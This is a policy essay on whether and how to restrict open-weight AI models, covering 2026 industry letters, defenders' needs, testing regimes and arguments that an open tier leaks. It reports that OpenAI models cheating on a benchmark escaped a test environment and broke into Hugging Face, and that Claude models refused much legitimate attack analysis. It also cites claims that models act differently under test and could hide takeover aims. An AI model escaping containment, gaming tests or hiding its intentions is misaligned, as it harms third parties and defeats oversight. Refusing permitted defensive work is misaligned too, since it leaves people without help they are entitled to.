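Many open-source advocates would object to a closed tier even if nobody could evade its restrictions. They want open models strong enough to compete with closed ones, and they doubt that a government could limit open models without helping the companies that sell access to closed ones.

### The letter of July 2026

Much of the American technology industry took this side in July 2026, when officials in Washington were considering limits on Chinese open models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, compares open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. Its signatories argue that start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on open models without training their own, and that open weights increase competition and let customers avoid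 depending on a single supplier.

The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of what they release and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose prohibition, and ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

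Twenty-five companies and groups signed at first, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Mistral, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the leading sellers of closed models, did not, but *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Google joined over the weekend. PPC Land soon counted 77 signatories, and Willison counted 235 on 2 August in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). A day later, Microsoft reported more than 270, still without Anthropic.

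The signatures show wide commercial support for open models, but the text is vague enough for companies to sign it while disagreeing about the details. A company could oppose "premature restrictions" and still accept a closed tier for a few dangerous models.

### What small models cannot replace

If people come to need frontier models for their work, they will depend on the companies that sell access, even if small models are open. The guest commentary *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) calls this "digital feudalism", in which workers and small businesses have to rent their tools from a handful of companies. If only weak models are open, a hospital has to choose between better performance and the privacy and control of open weights.

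People seem to want general models they can change. By August 2025, according to AI Frontiers, developers had shared over 38,000 derivatives of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. Nathan Lambert, who has helped build open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects that nearly every business could eventually use open models to make agents for its own field. But in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, he warns that being able to customise a model may not matter if closed models get too far ahead.

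Researchers also object that some of their work needs open access to strong, general models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites a project that simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech, which most closed models would have suppressed. A researcher studying how strong models make long plans cannot learn much from a model too weak to make them.

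One reply is that the industry letter's own signatories recommend keeping frontier models for the hardest problems and running "efficient, specialized models everywhere else". If they are right, an open tier of modest models would still bring many of the economic benefits.

Few users could run the largest models themselves, even if the weights were open. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (Interconnects, April 2026), Lambert roughly estimated that running a model with 8 trillion parameters would take about 100 high-end chips and cost around $10,000 a day. A small clinic would have to rent such a model from a hosting company. It could choose among competing hosts, but it would still have to send its data to an outside company, as it does with a closed model.

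The weights alone are also not enough to check a model fully. Landay warns in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that users may not know whether a model sends their data back to its developer. Kapoor and colleagues note that tracing how a model acquires a bias also requires the training data.

These replies do not justify a strict generality test, which would have closed the models that people adapt most. A hazard test is much easier to justify because most general models could stay open under it.

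### Power in a few companies

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that if a few closed providers dominate American AI, they will have too much power and may capture their regulators. Kapoor and colleagues add that a closed developer alone decides what its model may say, much as social media companies decide what people may post. They also worry that many applications will depend on one model and share its faults. They compare this to Meltdown and Spectre, security flaws that affected a large share of the world's computers because so many used the same kinds of processor.

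The events of June 2026 made this concern more concrete. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* reports that Anthropic placed hidden limits on Fable 5 for requests it suspected of distillation, and that AI researchers saw this as an attempt to hold back open-source research and centralise power. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that Anthropic's restrictions and the US government's order sped up efforts by companies and countries to secure AI "that no one else can terminate".

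Lambert also thinks competition from open models could slow the race to build stronger models. Customers who can use a good open model will pay less for a closed one, which leaves companies that sell closed models less money to invest. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, calls open models "inherently decelerationist" for this reason. Lambert agrees and welcomes the effect, because it would give society more time to deal with new abilities. But open models would also spread existing abilities faster, including dangerous ones.

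The main weakness in the argument about power is that publishing weights spreads the use of models more than the ability to build them. AI Frontiers concedes that only a few rich companies may be able to afford frontier training, and that they may publish their models only for a time. A business that builds on Qwen still depends on Alibaba for the next version. An open model can also be a single point of failure, because thousands of derivatives can inherit its faults.

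A tiered regime would leave customers some protection against a sudden shutdown, since they could switch to an open model. The better that model is, the more this helps, which is a strong reason to let the open tier include every model that is not seriously dangerous.

### Whether defenders need open models

Nvidia argues most forcefully that defenders need open models. On 27 July 2026 it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with more than 25 other companies and described open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". It argues that attackers will use advanced AI whatever the rules are, and that defenders respond too slowly if they cannot inspect, adapt and run comparable models on their own systems.

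A break-in that month at Hugging Face, the website that hosts open models, illustrated the argument. According to Axios, OpenAI models trying to cheat on a benchmark escaped from a test environment, exploited an unknown software flaw and entered Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to use Claude Opus and Fable to help analyse the attack, but they refused much of the work. In a post that Brookings quotes, Hugging Face explained that the models' safeguards did not distinguish between studying an exploit and launching one. Hugging Face then used a compressed version of the open-weight GLM-5.2, which helped it work out what had happened.

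Structured access could solve part of this problem, as it does for vetted defenders who have access to Mythos. But a company that has just discovered a break-in cannot wait for its application to be approved, so the provider would have to approve likely victims in advance. Some companies would also be unwilling to send their attack logs to an outside provider, especially if that provider's models had carried out the attack.

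GLM-5.2 was enough for Hugging Face, even though it was a few months behind the best closed models. But even if older models were generally open, a strict hazard test could have put GLM-5.2 in the closed tier, because it was good at hacking and refused none of SaferAI's dangerous requests. Closing models like it would hurt defenders.

The argument that open models help defenders as well as attackers is much stronger for hacking than for biology. A software company may be able to repair a flaw within days, while Anthropic points out that defending a population against a new virus could take years.

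Techdirt (2026), a technology blog, makes a related argument from the history of open-source software, where public scrutiny helps people find and fix flaws sooner. The comparison is less convincing for misuse, because people who run faulty software usually want the fix, while someone using a model to attack a hospital has no reason to install a safer version.

### Evidence before limits

The idea of judging open models by their marginal risk, or what they add to existing dangers, comes from Kapoor and colleagues. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) also recommends their six-step framework for assessing risk. The table applies the six steps to an imaginary fraud.

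| Step | Example: fraudulent emails to hospitals |
|---|---|
| 1. Specify the threat | A small gang poses as a medical supplier and asks for payment |
| 2. Estimate the existing risk | The gang can already write such emails by hand or with a closed chatbot |
| 3. Examine the existing defences | Hospitals use spam filters and confirm new bank details by telephone |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | Compare how many hospital staff the emails fool with and without the open model |
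| 5. Ask how hard the added risk is to defend against | The telephone check still works when the emails are better written |
| 6. State the uncertainties and assumptions | A later model might be able to imitate the supplier's voice |

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to studies of seven kinds of misuse, including scams, disinformation, cyberattacks and biological weapons. Most did not clearly assess marginal risk. Some disagreements about open models arose because researchers examined different steps of the framework and made different assumptions.

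AI Frontiers proposes that governments permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. Under this rule, governments would give less weight to an estimate of harm when confidence in it is low. They would also consider protections outside the model, such as controls on the ingredients for weapons.

The evidence has changed since these arguments first appeared. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found a lack of good studies, which does not show that the risk was low, and they expected the risk to change as models improved. In 2025, AI Frontiers still wrote that the best models gave attackers only negligible advantages. A year later, British and American testers watched Kimi K3 complete a simulated attack on a company network.

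A government that waited for proof of actual harm would also act too late, because it could not recall the weights. AI Frontiers partly accepts this and would, if necessary, require frontier developers to obtain an outside evaluation before release, share the results with government testers, and explain their decision to publish.

This comes close to a hazard test, and the remaining disagreement is about unclear results. AI Frontiers would allow the release because nobody has shown a serious risk, whereas Özcan and colleagues would first require the developer to show that the model is safe enough.

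### When the frontier moves and the limit does not

Lambert fears that a temporary limit on the capability of open models would make them a "permanent second class citizen". Closed models would keep improving while open ones waited for officials to raise the limit. In July 2026 Lambert expected the government to ban or indefinitely delay open models clearly better than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. The government had imposed no such ban by early December, and Moonshot AI had published two models stronger than GLM-5.2.

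Past fears about AI give some reason to worry that limits on open models will become outdated. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, and in 2023 many people thought an open model as good as GPT-4 would be extremely dangerous. A permanent government limit at either level would have kept many useful models closed.

AI Frontiers describes another difficulty, a "regulatory cliff". Several American states have proposed or adopted rules that exempt cheap or small models but could make larger developers liable for what other people do with their models. Open developers cannot supervise those people, so they may stay below the limit to avoid a vaguely defined liability.

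But a limit on a specific danger does not always need to rise with the frontier. A model that can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus is no safer to publish just because much stronger closed models exist. The limit should rise when defences improve, for instance because vaccine makers can respond faster.

Lambert's objection is stronger for hacking, because a fixed limit on hacking ability could also prevent open models from becoming better programmers. A government could reduce this problem by making each limit expire after a year unless officials justify renewing it with new evidence.

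### Who profits from the rule

In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, critics including Trump administration adviser David Sacks warn that closer scrutiny of open models could lead to regulatory capture, in which companies gain so much influence over regulation that it protects them instead of the public. Companies that sell closed models would gain customers if their open competitors could not publish strong models.

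Techdirt makes this charge against Anthropic. Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open models, but it wants safety tests for all sufficiently capable models and a crackdown on distillation. Techdirt argues that if the tests work, they will find dangerous abilities however a developer produced them, so the crackdown would only hurt cheaper competitors. It also warns that compulsory testing can become a box-checking exercise that only the largest companies can afford.

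Lambert describes the campaign against distillation as regulatory capture and sees a contradiction in Anthropic's position. He argues that if the company's models are as powerful as it claims, it should be able to stop competitors from copying them through its own interface. He also thinks that a company with a truly dangerous model should not let customers query it directly.

Forlini (2026) points out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that companies that defend open models have commercial motives too. Nvidia sells the chips that run them. Replit, which builds products on other companies' models, hopes that Chinese competition will lower prices. OpenAI may want to keep the government from deciding which models it can sell. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they do not show which side is right.

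Techdirt also leaves foreign developers out of its argument about distillation. An American testing law might not stop a Chinese company from publishing a dangerous model. Making distillation harder could delay that model and give defenders more time, though it would still benefit American companies.

Even a rule written in good faith can protect large companies, so it matters who runs the tests and who pays for them. Lambert wants the government to build up evaluators independent of the companies with the most money at stake. Public funding for tests of small developers' models would address much of Techdirt's concern about cost.

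### Models from other countries

If only the United States restricts open models, criminals can still download Chinese ones while law-abiding American companies go without. Lambert warns that this would leave defenders worse equipped than attackers, because the best American models have safeguards that block some security work. Just Security argues that controls may buy time but are unlikely to succeed when developers around the world share and adapt models.

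Brookings compares a ban on Chinese models to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars. It says the tariffs raised prices and reduced choice for Americans, while Chinese cars quickly became dominant in other countries. By the same reasoning, rules that hold back American open models would leave the rest of the world to build on Chinese ones.

Chinese models may not stay available, however. Webster notes that China's rules on generative AI require equal emphasis on development and security, and Beijing's proposed export controls could reduce the supply of new models. American policymakers cannot safely rely on such a reduction while Chinese companies keep publishing models.

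How much a domestic limit achieves depends on what people can already download from abroad. As long as the best American open models are less capable than the Chinese ones, restricting their release would deny attackers little. A limit would matter much more if an American company were about to publish a model with better hacking or biology skills than any foreign open model.

### How much restriction advocates would accept

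Techdirt comes closest to rejecting any limit on open release. It accepts that there are legitimate reasons for safety testing but prefers to let people use a technology and deal with harms as they appear. AI Frontiers would restrict technology designed for unlawful misuse or with no other plausible purpose. It wants general-purpose models, including frontier models, to be open by default.

Reflection AI, an American developer of open models, has taken a position closer to tiered openness. At a meeting about the government's planned review of new models, its representative argued that open models should get exemptions based on their capabilities, according to a report that Lambert quotes. Weaker models would presumably avoid the review, while the strongest might still have to go through it.

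Lambert opposes a national ban but does not want every frontier model to be open. In April, Lambert called a delay of 6 to 18 months between closed and open models a "total blessing" and accepted that publishing a model with enough hacking ability might be "morally grey". In July, Lambert thought that publishing Mythos would do relatively minor harm, but that an open model far ahead of all others would pose serious risks.

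Lambert therefore wants the strongest models to stay closed for a time, much as supporters of tiered openness do, but prefers to rely on the existing lag between closed and open models. Strict rules might persuade people that they no longer need to prepare, even though open models would eventually reach the same abilities. Lambert thinks only a global agreement could really limit open models' abilities, and that governments are not close to one.

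Nobody controls how far open models lag behind closed ones, which is the weakness of this position. In July, Lambert estimated the lag at three to five months, already well below the delay he had welcomed in April. If an open developer's model overtook the closed ones, Lambert's approach would depend on that developer choosing not to publish it.

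## Why restriction advocates think any open tier leaks

Lambert would leave the decision to developers. Many people who favour tighter restrictions think that even a legal limit would fail, because the models in the open tier would not stay as weak or narrow as they were on release. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People can add abilities to a model after its release.
2. Adding them gets cheaper every year.
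3. Tests before release miss some of what later methods can get out of a model.
4. Nobody can withdraw a model once other people have copies.
5. An open tier with a fixed boundary will therefore come to contain general-purpose and agent-capable models, whatever it contained at first.

The first four steps are empirical claims, and each fits some models better than others. The conclusion also depends on the added abilities being large. For example, a translation model that learns to summarise does not become dangerous.

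The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works mainly on the risk that people will lose control of AI, made most of this argument in a letter to NTIA (MIRI, 2024). It thought the models of the time were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe, and saw their value to outside researchers as a reason to make them more open. But it wanted to set a precedent for later models, so that developers would publish weights only when they could be confident of causing no significant harm.

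### How well the argument holds up

People can change a released model in many ways, and Toh and Jain point out that the developer may never know. They then ask whether anyone can still control what other people make from the model.

The additions can be substantial. Morrison and colleagues, for example, made a chatbot much better at using tools. But nearly every successful project started from a general model. Turning a cassava-leaf checker into an agent would require training the agent almost from scratch. The open tier is therefore much more likely to leak through its small general models than through its truly narrow ones.

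There is also good evidence that training a model of a given ability takes less computing each year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the amount needed falls to a third annually. By the paper's figures, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. After three years of progress at that rate, an equally capable model would need 1/27 as many operations, and the same chips could train it in 27 days. A single invention can speed this up. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by an estimated factor of 7.2.

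These figures are for training a model from scratch. Removing a model's refusals or restoring its knowledge of one missing subject already costs so little that further savings hardly matter. Cheaper training also weakens the closed tier, because keeping an old model's weights secret achieves little once a small company can train its equal in a month. If this part of the argument is right, it is a reason to limit training and research as well as publication, as Scher and colleagues propose.

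*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, uses the term "capability overhang" for abilities that pre-release tests missed and later improvements bring out. Outside tests of hacking ability have shown that this happens. MIRI adds that a model may recognise a test and behave differently, and cites Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus as an early example.

The argument depends on how much the tests usually miss, which is unknown. A safety margin can cover a model slightly more capable than its tests showed, but no practical margin would cover one that unexpectedly turned out to have expert-level skill in virology.

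Nobody can withdraw copies of a model that people have already downloaded, but governments can make the model harder to get and run. Mark MacCarthy argues in Tech Policy Press that most people would need a website such as Hugging Face to download a banned model, or a cloud company to run it, and that the law can reach both. Ordinary companies would avoid a model available only on the dark web. Such restrictions would work best for the largest models, which need many expensive chips, and worst for models that run on a laptop. MacCarthy acknowledges that American law cannot easily reach services abroad, and wants the United States to work with China on enforcement.

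### What different advocates would restrict

Aguirre would let people build AI tools but block systems that are highly intelligent, general and autonomous at once. An appendix to *Keep the Future Human* lets the regulator lower the compute limit as algorithms improve and training needs less compute. Anyone who trained or ran one of the blocked systems would also be strictly liable for the harm it did, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. A developer who published such a system might have to pay for harm a stranger caused with a copy.

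Scher and colleagues at MIRI go much further. They have drafted an international agreement, led by the United States and China, to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They expect the halt to last decades if necessary. They would prefer to limit models by ability, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they base the limits on compute instead.

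| Training run | Rule in the draft | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed | Most small research models |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and developers may use only listed techniques | Llama 3 8B, at 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited, with exceptions for uses that officials consider safe | Kimi K2, at about 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Prohibited | Training Llama 3 8B on another 2.1 trillion tokens |

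The draft's rules on training and research contain no separate ban on publishing weights. A developer could apparently publish a new model from the lowest band without asking anyone. In the middle band, inspectors could refuse to approve the training, and officials could pause it if the model showed worrying abilities, before there were finished weights to publish. Apart from the exceptions, a company could not train a new model above 10²⁴ operations even if it planned to keep the weights on its own servers, so the closed tier would stop growing too.

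Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot feasibly stop people from using models that are already public. They think governments can prevent large modifications, because these take many chips, and any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Small modifications would not be monitored. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach their filtered models the missing biology, each attempt took about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly one eight-hundredth of the level at which monitoring would begin. The agreement might keep someone from turning an old open model into a much stronger general one, but it would not stop people from removing the model's safeguards.

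The draft agreement would let officials permit training runs above 10²⁴ operations for narrow uses they considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology. Research on drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. These exemptions make sense in an agreement aimed at superintelligence but are less reassuring about misuse, because a model that designs medicines might also help someone design a weapon. In testimony to Canadian legislators published by openparliament.ca, MIRI's Malo Bourgon asked whether anyone would want such a model to be open-source.

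*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, also aims to prevent superintelligence, in this case for 20 years. International institutions would then keep the restrictions from collapsing while scientists worked out how to build powerful AI that people could control. In the interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti says the plan would keep AI as a tool that helps people rather than let it become a "successor species". These aims leave room for narrow open models but do not specify how capable an open general model could be. However, a 20-year ban on everyone would be hard to enforce if anyone could download models just below the limit.

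*Superintelligence Strategy* acknowledges that open weights have benefits, including for safety research, but argues that it is irresponsible to publish models capable of creating weapons of mass destruction. It calls for thorough testing and an independent risk assessment before the release of models that might have such abilities.

### Whether compulsory testing amounts to a ban

Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, rejects a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Amodei's main worry is that an authoritarian government could build stronger AI than the United States has, a risk that exists whether or not the weights are public. The second worry is misuse. Stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not help with that, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing AI.

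Amodei instead asks for tighter controls on selling chips to China, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Before release, evaluators would check models for dangerous hacking and biology skills and for alignment problems. Amodei welcomes proposals to exempt weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, and says the testing would have to be global and include China to be effective.

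Critics doubted that Amodei had really rejected a ban. Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, argues that advocating what amounts to a ban on open models is advocating a ban. According to Techdirt, Amodei opposes a ban but asks the government to outlaw the conditions that make good open models possible. White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

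*When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* adds that the set of regulated companies "expands by design", because Anthropic would replace a compute threshold with a capability test as training gets cheaper. It also shows what customers could lose, since Z.AI charges $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2 and Anthropic charges $50 for Fable 5. Expanding the boundary is a reasonable response to cheaper training, since a fixed one would soon miss dangerous models, but a small developer exempt today could not count on staying exempt.

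The effect of testing depends largely on what happens to a model that fails, which Amodei's three proposals do not specify. MacCarthy, who supports testing, thinks it will be effective only if governments ban dangerous models that fail. Because evaluators would have to test an open model without its safeguards, it could fail a test that an equally capable closed model passed. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If that is right, a strict test could soon block every new open model near the frontier.

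Amodei's denial is still accurate in that the test would not ban open models as a category. It would exempt weaker ones, closed models could fail it too, and developers could publish an open model that passed. Amodei thinks testing should determine whether open models are riskier, and mentions the removable modules that AE Studio developed with Anthropic as one promising way to make open models safer.

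Such a test would therefore come closer to a ban if developers can't remove dangerous abilities without damaging the rest of the model. An open model might pass a biology test and still be useful for most other work, but a low limit on hacking ability would exclude the best open coding models. For those models, the test would amount to a ban, as the critics say, even if Amodei is right that it isn't meant as one.

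### Waiting for a first warning

Alexander is neutral on open weights but expects open release of the strongest models to become unsustainable eventually. Alexander still argues against putting political effort into a ban now, because closed models are about six months ahead, which would give their developers time to warn others and prepare defences before open models reached the same abilities. The six-month figure fits estimates of the gap in hacking ability better than the newest estimate of the gap in overall ability, which is shorter.

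The lag between open and closed models is also hard to predict. In March 2024, MIRI used a rough comparison to estimate it at about two years, and suggested that open models might match the closed models of that time by early 2026. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 405B had passed them by July 2024.

Alexander's second argument is that governments rarely make sacrifices to prevent a disaster but react strongly after a smaller one. Criminals might use open models to do billions of dollars of damage, and governments would then ban the models long before the internet collapsed. Alexander also expects AI to make bioterrorist attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. An early attack might kill two people instead of one, and the government would panic and ban the models.

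Alexander admits that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no small attack before a catastrophic one. Even if there were, a ban that followed it would leave every published model in circulation. The ban would come in time only if those models, even with later additions, still fell well short of enabling a catastrophe. The leakage argument weakens Alexander's case most on this point, because it gives reasons to expect that people will keep improving old models.

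Alexander makes an exception for superintelligence. A system trying to take over would hide its intentions until it was ready, so there might be no early warning, and people would have to act in advance.

### Whether a leaking tier is worth having

A leak adds little risk if attackers can already get the same ability elsewhere. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* reports that in June 2026, around the time the US government cut off access to Anthropic's models, Moonshot AI and Z.AI made comparable models available to anyone. Calling them comparable was generous, because they lagged in hacking. Still, a derivative of an approved model would have to be better than those Chinese models to give attackers much additional help. But if each leak is judged against what is already available, a series of small leaks could go unchallenged.

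Preventing every leak would require sweeping controls. Under the draft agreement, inspectors would work inside data centres, officials would interview researchers, and anyone with more than about $500,000 worth of networked AI chips would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse these powers and that the world would lose some benefits of AI. They accept these drawbacks because they think superintelligence could kill everyone, and that anyone who controlled it would hold more power than any government has now. Alexander shares the worry about dependence on a few companies, and fears that without open weights users might become "corporate serfs".

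A tier that leaks slowly could still be useful if it gives defenders more time. Suppose a new hacking ability appears first in a closed model, and 1,000 hospitals have to repair their systems before the ability reaches the open tier. The table shows how many would still be vulnerable when it does, for two invented rates of repair.

| Delay before the ability reaches the open tier | 10% of the remaining hospitals repaired each month | 2% repaired each month |
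|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 729 | 941 |
| 6 months | 531 | 886 |
| 12 months | 282 | 785 |

Extending the delay from three months to twelve would protect 447 more hospitals at the faster rate, but only 156 more at the slower one. The delay therefore helps most with dangers people can fix quickly, such as software flaws, and less with a new virus.

Defenders can use the time only if they have access to the stronger model. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that they need it first, because attackers who start with the same model can do a lot of damage before everyone has repaired their systems. Open release can at best make the two sides equal. Mowshowitz adds that attackers used to be short of talent, since few skilled people want to be criminals, and that AI removes much of that disadvantage. By this reasoning, holding dangerous models in a closed tier for a year would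 help even if they eventually got out, as long as hospitals and software companies could use them during that year.

A delay also lasts only until another developer publishes an equally capable model. If a Chinese developer did so after three months, American hospitals would get only three months of delay, whatever American law required.

Scher and colleagues think even a worldwide delay would not be enough by itself. Society can recover from many hospital break-ins, but they think it could not recover from one uncontrolled superintelligence, so they want an agreement under which nobody builds one. A leaking tier could serve their purpose only if what leaked stayed far below superintelligence, or if researchers used the delay to learn how to control such a system.
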